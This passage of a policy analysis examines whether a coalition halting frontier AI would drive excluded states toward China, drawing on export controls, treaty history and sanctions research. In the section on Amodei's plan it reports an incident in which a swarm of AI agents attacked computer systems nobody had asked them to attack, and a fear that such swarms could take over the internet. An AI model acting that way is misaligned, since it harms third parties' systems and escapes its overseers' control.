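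A backdated cutoff would deny states the benefit of whatever they did during the talks. The NPT, for example, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before January 1, 1967, eighteen months before it opened for signature. India therefore gained no legal status from its later tests, but it kept what it learned from them. A halt agreement could similarly require members to surrender any chips they bought, and delete any models they trained, after the talks were announced. The companies concerned would have broken no law at the time, so their governments would probably demand compensation or refuse to sign. Inspectors would also need reliable records from before they arrived, and they could never be sure that a state had deleted every copy of a model.

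Backdating would do little about a state that never meant to join, because the coalition could not make it give anything back without using force. The date that matters for such a state is when its last supplier stops selling to it.

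## Whether exclusion pushes states into a rival technology bloc

A state outside the halt can keep buying as long as another outside state will sell to it. If several states that refused the halt traded mostly with one another, they would form a technology bloc, a group that shares suppliers, standards and models and depends little on anyone else. Critics of the American chip controls expect something like this. The Internet Governance Project argues that a state that uses its supply network as a weapon always loses market share, because the states it shuts out try to rely on it less. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, agree that coercion makes states leave the network, and think repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

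But a state that leaves one supplier needs another, and for AI the only serious alternative is China. A rival bloc is therefore mainly a risk if the coalition forms without China.

### What partners could add

Partners most obviously bring customers. The chipmaker in the earlier learning-curve example needs about seven years to match the import price if its output grows by half each year. If foreign buyers doubled its orders from the second year on, and its factories could fill them, it would need about five and a half. Partners may also sell parts or machines that the main supplier lacks. Engineers who adapt one another's models pick up skills they would otherwise have to learn alone.

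Pooling the partners' existing compute would help less. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. If China had 15 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and gained the use of all the remaining 10 percent, its compute would rise by two thirds. That equals about four and a half months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. The real gain would be far smaller, because much of that 10 percent is in countries like Japan that are very unlikely to join China, and most of the chips are American designs that the coalition would stop replacing.

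So a rival bloc would matter mostly by funding a chip industry over many years. That requires a supplier with chips to spare and members who would rather buy from that supplier than from the coalition.

### The Soviet bloc's shared computers

In December 1969 the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed to turn the Soviet plan to copy IBM's System/360 into a joint project, the Unified System. Cuba and Romania joined a few years later. The Soviet Union and East Germany built the larger machines, Hungary built the smallest, and Bulgaria specialized in disk drives and other storage equipment. Bulgaria had hardly any electronics industry in 1960 and built a substantial one on orders from its allies, so the pooled market had some of the effect the theory predicts.

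The computers still came out years after the American ones they copied. Pooling couldn't supply the most important inputs, because all the members were short of them. None could make chips as good as the best Western ones, and several got designs from the West when they could. Hungary's machine came from a French design, and Romania built its main computers under license from a French company. In the 1980s East Germany tried to make advanced memory chips itself. A report to its leaders in October 1989 admitted that the country's microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies.

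A bloc around China would have the same weakness, because American allies make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and the best high-bandwidth memory, and none of China's likely partners makes either.

A bloc led by China would also lack the political and military ties that held the Soviet bloc together. Western export controls gave Soviet bloc members a reason to cooperate on computers, but they were already allies, and Soviet troops were stationed in several of them. China has no comparable hold over Malaysia or Egypt.

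### Russia since 2022

Russia is the best recent case of exclusion driving a state towards China. After it invaded Ukraine, nearly all the leading chip-producing countries stopped selling it advanced technology. American officials told the Associated Press in April 2024 that China had supplied about 90 percent of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 and most of its machine tool imports late that year.

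China has been a cautious partner to Russia. In December 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Beijing had blocked exports of Loongson processors, a Chinese design, because of their military uses. Many of the chips that reached Russia through China and Hong Kong were Western brands resold by traders. When Washington threatened in December 2023 to penalize foreign banks that helped Russia's military industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. The United States could therefore still put pressure on Russia's main replacement supplier.

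Russian companies have found Chinese models easier to get than Chinese chips. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its T-pro language models on Alibaba's Qwen, and the state-owned Sberbank announced plans in early 2025 for joint AI research with Chinese scientists. Access to Chinese models gives Russian companies better AI than they could have trained alone, but Russia is still far from the frontier. Its market for AI chips is also too small to speed up China's program much. Exclusion drew the two countries together but did not produce a fast AI program in Russia. Russia is a poor test case, though, because its war economy has many other uses for its money.

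### What China can offer

Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 equals less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Chinese buyers already wait a long time for its chips. China could still export some for political reasons. If it sent a tenth of Huawei's output abroad, or about 88,000 H100-equivalents, its own companies would lose about 3 percent of their compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, they would make up the loss in about a week.

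But China could equip only a favored country with those chips, not a whole region. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report on a project in Malaysia, where ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a local cloud company to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. These do roughly as much arithmetic as 80,000 H100s. A tenth of Huawei's annual output would replace the chips in about one such project.

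A single state with a modest number of chips could still break the rules of a halt. With 1 percent of Huawei's chip output, it could in theory pass the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training limit in MIRI's draft in little more than a day. Models trained with that much compute have existed for years, so the breach would be a problem for enforcement long before it was dangerous in itself.

#### Open-weight models

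Open-weight models are China's most successful AI export. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that the number of Chinese open-weight models grew rapidly after 2022, and that Qwen and DeepSeek models spread quickly among developers in both China and the United States. Versions adapted by outside developers often matched or beat the official release of the same size, and small models improved the most. Foreign users thus not only use Chinese models but also improve them, which is one way a bloc could speed up its leader's program.

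However, the spread of Chinese open models is poor evidence that a bloc is forming. Researchers in the United States engage with these models about as often as researchers in China do, so people seem to choose them because they are cheap and useful rather than out of political loyalty. American patents hardly mention them, but companies may prefer not to disclose that they use them. A state that has downloaded a model can also keep running it without China's help, and depends on China only for newer models.

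Under a halt, the coalition would forbid its citizens to do advanced work on these models, so China would lose many of the outside developers who now improve them. A rival bloc would have to find replacements among far fewer developers.

#### Diplomacy and China's own export controls

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies. China's action plan on AI governance, released that month, calls for cross-border work on open-source models and shared AI resources. These proposals appeal to governments that resent depending on American companies. If a halt coalition excluded those governments, they could use such an organization to coordinate and perhaps to object together. But China proposed it as open to all countries, and membership alone would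 not give a country access to chips.

China also wants to control exports of its own AI technology. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

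If Beijing adopts the draft, partners will find it easier to use Chinese AI than to get what they need to build their own. That would suit a government that wants customers and influence but not new competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China might also withhold future open models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A state that chose Chinese technology to escape American pressure would have to trust China not to cut off access to new models.

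### How the middle tier reacted to the diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 nearly tested what happens when one state sorts all the others into tiers of access to advanced chips. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access, shut out arms-embargoed countries such as China almost entirely, and capped how much computing power everyone else could import. This middle tier included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the Gulf monarchies and most members of the European Union.

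Friendly governments offended by the rule's tiers responded mainly by complaining to Washington. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission objected that it split EU members and argued that Europe was a business opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland pressed for better treatment. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration dropped the rule in May amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The Internet Governance Project counts such diplomatic splits among the main weaknesses of the controls, and the tiers did cause offense, but these governments were asking for more American chips.

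The United Arab Emirates moved closest to the United States. It reached an agreement with the United States on a five-gigawatt AI campus, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that in exchange it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The Emirati company G42 had promised to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, so the country's shift toward the United States began before the rule.

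In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but the government distanced itself from her announcement within about a day. The US government had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American rules.

The rule is only weak evidence about how states would respond to a long exclusion, because the caps never took effect. An administration issued it in its last week in office, so every government had good reason to lobby and wait. Their success may also have taught them that protest works, and a halt coalition that wanted its rules to last would have to keep them in place despite such protests.

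### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in time, so it withdrew both models everywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser note in Lawfare that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. A second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos, and foreign users regained access to Fable on July 1.

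The order cut off allies as suddenly as anyone else. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Here too, allies asked for better terms from their existing supplier. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that governments tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" access scheme at the G7.

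It is harder to show that they then invested in their own AI because of the order. Most of the national programs that Woodward and Rogoyski describe were under way before June. The European Union had already planned to raise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. In November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The June order may have strengthened the case for the larger number, but Europe had worried about falling behind for years, and nobody has separated the two motives.

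These programs also do little to reduce dependence on the United States. The Center for a New American Security finds that about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. Europe's gigafactories would use imported chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently. They think smaller states should spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic computing capacity that can run open-weight models, since training a frontier model may cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027.

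Such a fallback would often run on Chinese models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers and helped make Chinese open models attractive. This is plausible, though the models were already spreading quickly before June. The US government could respond by trying to stop its allies from using them. In July, amid reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, a group of companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights.

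Satellite navigation suggests what allies might do if they lost access for longer. The United States kept the ability to deny civilian users GPS in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own system (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), together spending tens of billions of dollars. They did not build a joint rival system, although China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003 before concentrating on BeiDou. If AI followed this pattern, exclusion would produce several expensive national programs, each slower than a joint one. A halt coalition would have more programs to watch, but it might have more time before any of them became dangerous.

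### Southeast Asia after November 2026

Southeast Asia has had more reason than most regions to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region's professed neutrality as part of its appeal to American and Chinese technology companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates in its base case that 32 percent of the working data-center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could reach 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The region supplies two thirds of the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

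The chips Chinese companies rent in these countries are American, even though the arrangement looks like the start of a Chinese-led bloc. If these countries broke with Washington, they would bring China land, buildings and electricity but lose access to the chips that drew Chinese companies there. Garcia Herrero thinks Chinese chips cannot immediately replace them.

Five days after the November rule brought these four countries under its license requirement, the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting chips, and six related firms.

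Malaysia's government complied, declaring that data centers must follow the American rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and telling operators not to host or serve the seven blacklisted firms (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Investment helps explain why. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. American investors were its largest foreign source, at about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion from China.

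*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global) reports that Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chips fell, and Asian data centers looked for American customers (Stan 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The rule's exception for American-owned buyers encourages this search because it gives data center owners a way to stay in business without Chinese customers.

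These reactions span only a few weeks, and some of the damage will show up later. Data centers that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a license. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in the region might never materialize. Half-empty sites with electricity contracts would suit Huawei chips, but Huawei doesn't have enough to sell.

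Malaysia is also still considering Huawei. In September, Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project worth about $494 million. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that Malaysia had not signed anything and that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. Сизов (2026), covering the same report in the Ukrainian article *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, adds that Malaysian officials regard the choice as purely commercial. Huawei was also bidding to build a data center for Egypt's government, which led the Trump administration to prepare a rival offer. If interest in Huawei can bring a better American bid, governments have good reason to show interest without committing to it.

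A halt coalition would make this balancing harder, because under MIRI's draft only members would be offered supervised chips, with a presumption of denial for everyone else. Most governments in Malaysia's position would probably choose the side that has the chips, at least for now. But in Epoch AI's optimistic projection, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and a tenth of that would exceed all the compute Chinese firms now rent abroad. If a halt began without China and lasted into the 2030s, the states it shut out could have a second supplier worth siding with.

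## Whether universal safety rules provoke less backlash than containment

Fewer states might look for a second supplier if the coalition's demands did not seem aimed at anyone in particular. The coalition could describe the halt as a safety rule for the whole world, without mentioning a Chinese threat. It could have the United Nations make the demand instead of Washington. Or it could itself stop building advanced AI. The last option would be a huge sacrifice and the first only a change of wording, though people often call all three framing.

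MIRI's draft would bind the states that join it, whereas American chip controls leave American developers free to build. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something in between. China's reply is some of the best evidence of how it might respond to a halt coalition.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He was also worried by an incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within six to twelve months.

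Amodei proposed that companies go on training models but take long enough to make them safe, and that outside evaluators with employee-level access confirm that they had. He said explicitly that he was not proposing a halt. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

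The plan also depends on keeping China behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei expected those projects to take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they survived, to be able to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore asked Washington to keep denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, rented compute and distillation. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

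CAISI put the American lead at about eight months. If American developers worked at three quarters speed and Chinese developers did not slow down, the lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear in two years and eight months. If chip denial also slowed the Chinese developers by a quarter, the Americans could keep to the slower pace indefinitely without losing their lead.

This calculation leaves out how much Chinese developers learn from American models. As in Gan's model, a slower leader would also slow its followers. The Americans could probably slow down for longer without losing their lead than the calculation implies, even without tighter controls.

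On November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He restated his international proposal as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the sequel concerns American law, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build the next one. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

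These limits are small, but they bind the company that is asking for restraint. They don't address China's objection to the chip controls, which Amodei wants to keep whether or not American companies slow down.

### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials responded to the first essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever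 wins AI wins".

The phrase "Cold War script" came from Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper. In the Chinese text of its commentary, which Beijing Daily republished, the newspaper objects mainly to the order of events in Amodei's plan. It fairly describes the plan as first cutting China off to widen the gap, and only then negotiating a joint slowdown, on conditions. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports the further charge that he wanted to exclude China from global AI governance. That charge is exaggerated, since he says global pacing will require China's cooperation.

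Global Times also interviewed three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought he wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that if people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. A state newspaper chose these experts, so the interviews do not show how common their views are.

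Some critics outside China are also suspicious of Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the American critic Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made a similar comparison about one of his earlier essays.

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that earlier that summer, in June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but officials did not respond to them. They did respond to Amodei, and nearly all their criticism concerned what he said about China, not whether AI should slow down.

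This comparison is useful but limited. Amodei's essay attracted much more attention, partly because Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it, and official silence over the summer did not mean approval. Amodei also combined hostile language about the Chinese Communist Party with a request to deny China chips, and the reaction does not show which mattered more.

Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism but not outright rejection in China's wider technology and policy community. Some influential people told them they were increasingly worried about the dangers of frontier AI and interested in pacing. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) likewise think Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

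An angry press conference also doesn't show that a state is speeding up its AI program. None of these replies announced new spending, and China was already committed to making its own chips. The essay may have had more effect on researchers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a viral September 13 post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu compared Anthropic having permanent control of the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave this fear as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which releases its models openly. Zhang thinks Chinese researchers who know the American AI community well are starting to see its safety arguments as anti-Chinese ideology.

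A government that wanted a crash program would need people like Liu, who would be more willing to join if they saw American safety proposals as a plan to keep China down. But Liu had chosen DeepSeek before the essay appeared. He also wrote that he keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and a credible halt would remove that reason.

### Talks between the two governments

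The US and Chinese governments were already discussing AI while Amodei and the Chinese press were arguing. Fudan University (2026) credited Trump's visit to Beijing in May with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced further cooperation and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the announcement.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

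The September talks thus produced a practical arrangement, while the November talks produced a principle that each side described differently. Both put the two countries on equal terms, and neither limits how fast either country develops AI. China accepted them soon after denouncing Amodei's plan, and in the same autumn that Washington tightened its controls on rented compute. Containment therefore doesn't prevent China from agreeing to equal rules that require it to give up very little. It is much less clear whether China would accept a rule that required it to give up a lot under the same conditions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asks what cooperation on frontier safety would even mean while the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute.

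Whether containment gains time overall depends partly on how much it reduces the chance of a deal. Based on Rhodium Group's numbers, strict enforcement of the chip controls would delay China by an extra 4.7 months in 2027. The alternative could be an agreement under which both countries hold back for two years. Relaxing enforcement would then gain more time on average if it raised the chance of that agreement by more than about 20 percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it would raise that chance, because Washington has never offered China a serious limit on American AI.

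### Who makes the demand

Human rights research gives some support to the idea that people resist pressure more when it comes from a rival. The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones ran survey experiments in which Chinese citizens read foreign criticism of their country's record. American criticism tended to make them defend the record because they saw it as an attack on China. Criticism from less hostile sources was less likely to have this effect. He also found that Chinese state media often choose to publicize criticism from rivals. Officials may likewise have responded to Amodei's essay rather than the friendlier calls for a slowdown because it was more useful to them at home.

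Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied governments instead of citizens. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, states make recommendations about one another's human rights, and the state under review decides which to accept. Governments were more likely to accept a recommendation from a strategic partner than a very similar one from a state with weaker ties. But accepting a recommendation requires little of a government, far less than a halt would.

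In the most relevant experiment on the United Nations, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese citizens about a crisis rather than a treaty: an imaginary confrontation over the Diaoyu Islands in which their government backed down. Respondents disapproved less if the government explained that it was accepting UN mediation, but not if it backed down in the face of an American military threat. Yue found that concessions damage a Chinese government by making it look irresolute, so a UN invitation might make it easier for Beijing to join a halt, even if it did nothing to slow China's AI program should Beijing refuse.

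The evidence from Russia and Serbia is less encouraging. Frye's Russian respondents reacted almost identically to reminders of American and European sanctions, and the Serbian opposition that Galtung described resented even UN sanctions. Most other experiments on UN endorsement survey people in the country that would use force, usually Americans, so they provide little evidence of how people in the target country would react.

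China can also veto any Security Council sanctions against it, so a coalition formed to pressure China would have to seek endorsement elsewhere. A coalition that included China could use the Council against smaller states.

### Equal treaties and unequal ones

India has always called the NPT discriminatory because it lets only five states keep nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both stayed out of the treaty but joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The convention requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks. India had previously denied having any chemical weapons, but it declared a stockpile in 1997 and finished destroying it in 2009.

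The convention also puts pressure on outsiders by barring its members from selling them certain chemicals. India complained much more about the Australia Group, in which exporting countries set their own controls on chemical sales, including sales to members of the convention. This suggests that states tolerate trade restrictions more readily when everyone accepts the same obligations.

But chemical weapons were much easier to give up than nuclear ones. India could destroy its chemical stockpile and still deter Pakistan and China, so it might also have refused a nuclear treaty with the same rules for everyone. The NPT also has almost as many members as the chemical convention, about 190 each. Its unequal rules have caused lasting resentment, and 122 states voted in 2017 for a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons for everyone. Yet few states refused to join the NPT because of its inequality,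 and those that did had strong military reasons to want a bomb.

China's record suggests that backlash depends more on a rule's effects than on whether the rule is formally equal. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned every member from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water or in space. But the three countries had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground, while China had not yet tested a bomb. Beijing called the treaty a fraud intended to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and fourteen months later it tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere. China also long attacked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, then joined it in 1992 as one of the five states the treaty permits to have nuclear weapons.

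Beijing would probably judge an AI treaty the same way. If both countries slowed down by the same percentage, the United States would stay ahead, so even a pacing agreement without chip controls might look to Beijing like a way to protect the American lead. A low cap on training, like the one in MIRI's draft, would restrict the United States more than China, because American companies could not use most of their extra compute. But they would still have better existing models and more chips, and could pull ahead quickly if the agreement collapsed. To reassure China, the coalition might have to reduce that advantage too, for example by putting large clusters under joint control.

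### Why costly restraint persuades more than wording

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it. A coalition that wanted to contain China would describe its treaty as a safety measure, and so would a coalition worried only about superintelligence. Beijing cannot tell them apart from the wording alone.

Actions can be more informative than statements. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the coalition cares only about safety. Suppose also that a coalition of that kind would certainly stop its own training, while one that wanted containment would stop only 10 percent of the time. If Beijing sees the coalition stop, it should raise its estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 81 percent. If both kinds of coalition would make the same peaceful statements, hearing them should leave the estimate at 30 percent.

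Hostile language is different, because a coalition concerned only with safety would have little reason to talk about widening America's lead. Careless wording may therefore do real harm even if careful wording does little good. This would explain why Amodei's few demands about China attracted more attention in Beijing than the rest of his essay.

Beijing would also need to be able to verify that the coalition had stopped. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies the same rules to every member but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people, some of whose scientists believed the United States was cheating too. The equal rules did not slow that program, because neither side could check what the other was doing.

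Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical verification would let both countries pace AI development without having to trust each other. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare such measures. These measures are not ready yet, and Leicht and Singer say it is unclear what is technically possible. Amodei's evaluators would not reassure Beijing much in the meantime, since his example is METR, an American nonprofit. MIRI's requirement that Chinese inspectors approve large American training runs would give China much better evidence, but American companies and security officials would strongly resist it.

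### Support from other states

Even if Beijing ignored the coalition's wording, the coalition would need help from many other governments, and some may care who writes the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the body with authority to restrict dangerous AI needs legitimacy beyond any single coalition, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks should help set the standards. China is already looking for partners among developing countries, and Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

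The sanctions on Iran show how much international approval can matter. Russia and China voted for the UN sanctions of 2006 to 2010, and after the last of those resolutions Russia cancelled a sale of air-defense missiles to Iran. When the United States restored its own sanctions in 2018 without UN approval, Britain, France and Germany set up a company to help their firms keep trading with Iran. It completed only one known transaction, because European firms feared losing access to American banks and customers. China continued to buy Iranian oil.

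American power changed what European companies did, even though their governments thought the policy was wrong. It did not work on China, which had the means to keep trading. For now, most governments asked to enforce a chip embargo would be in Europe's position. But a government that complies only because it fears Washington could stop once Huawei has enough chips to sell.

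## Whether pressure that ends on joining leads states to join or to build

A government that fears sanctions has a reason to give in only if giving in will end them. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a gunman who says "one more step and I shoot." The gunman is also promising not to shoot someone who stops, and without that promise the victim has no reason to stop. Political scientists call this promise an assurance, and a halt coalition would make one to every state it pressed to join.

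### Why strong states struggle to reassure

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats easier to believe and its assurances harder to believe, because a strong state can always make another demand. They tested this by asking 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later pressed Vietnam for more.

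Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. It also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist, a slightly larger effect than that of military superiority. But the respondents were members of the public, and Americans would lose much less by conceding islands that Japan administers than China would lose by accepting a halt.

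*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) finds several reasons why a state under pressure over its nuclear program might expect punishment even after it complied. South Africa's leaders thought that giving up nuclear weapons would not end the pressure, because other governments were also sanctioning them over apartheid. Iran worried that Israel, which was not part of the nuclear talks, could attack regardless of any agreement. Iraq feared that each admission would lead to new demands, so it admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that Iraq would be under sanctions whether or not it let inspectors in.

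China could have three worries about joining a halt. Washington restricts chip sales partly because of China's military, so the restrictions might stay after China joined. Congress or a later president could bring them back, as happened with sanctions on Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal. And a full declaration of China's data centers would double as a list of targets. The coalition could reduce the first two worries by listing in the treaty which controls end when a state joins, and by having Congress write that into law, but the third seems harder to remove.

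Some states would need much less reassurance. In Kydd and McManus's model, from *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful but assurances matter only when war would break out without them. A small state with no other quarrel with the coalition might simply believe that the pressure was about AI.

### The choice between joining, waiting and building

An outside state can join, build as fast as it can, or wait, which means staying out without racing. D is the harm the state suffers from denial, A is the value of the access that members get, and q is the chance that the coalition keeps its offer. A state that joins also loses S, which covers the frontier work it gives up and the inspections it accepts. If the coalition breaks its word, the state loses S and still suffers D. Waiting lets the state choose later, which is worth W. Building is worth B, which is the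 chance of success times the prize, minus the effort.

- Join: q · A − (1 − q) · D − S
- Wait: W − D
- Build: B − D

Joining is best when q · (A + D) exceeds S plus the greater of W and B. Because trust (q) multiplies both the reward (A) and the penalty (D), no amount of pressure will make the state join if q is zero. The penalty is the same whether the state waits or builds, so it doesn't favor either. But denying the state chips also lowers B, which makes waiting more attractive relative to building.

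In this example S is 3, W is 1 and B is 2, in arbitrary units. At the start, the state loses 6 from denial, access is worth 4, and the state thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the coalition will keep its offer.

| | Join | Wait | Build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −3.0 | −5 | −4 | Join |
| Denial costs 10 | −4.6 | −9 | −8 | Join |
| Denial costs 10, trust falls to 30% | −8.8 | −9 | −8 | Build |
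| Trust falls to 30%, access is worth 12 | −3.6 | −5 | −4 | Join |
| Trust falls to 30%, building is worth 0 | −6.0 | −5 | −6 | Wait |

Harsher denial makes joining more attractive if the state still trusts the coalition as much as before. If the state takes the harshness as hostility and its trust halves, it builds instead. The coalition could make up for the lost trust by tripling the value of access, which would be expensive, or it could make building hopeless, in which case the state waits. A coalition that mainly wanted to prevent superintelligence could accept that outcome, although waiting would become less safe as the state's chip industry improved.

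### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014), reports that sanctions succeeded in about a third of 224 episodes since 1914. He counts an episode as a success if the sanctioning government got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially. The success rate was 46 percent when the two sides had been on cordial terms and 18 percent when they had been antagonists, and it was 27 percent against autocracies and 47 percent against democracies. By these figures, Japan would be a promising target for sanctions and China a very poor one.

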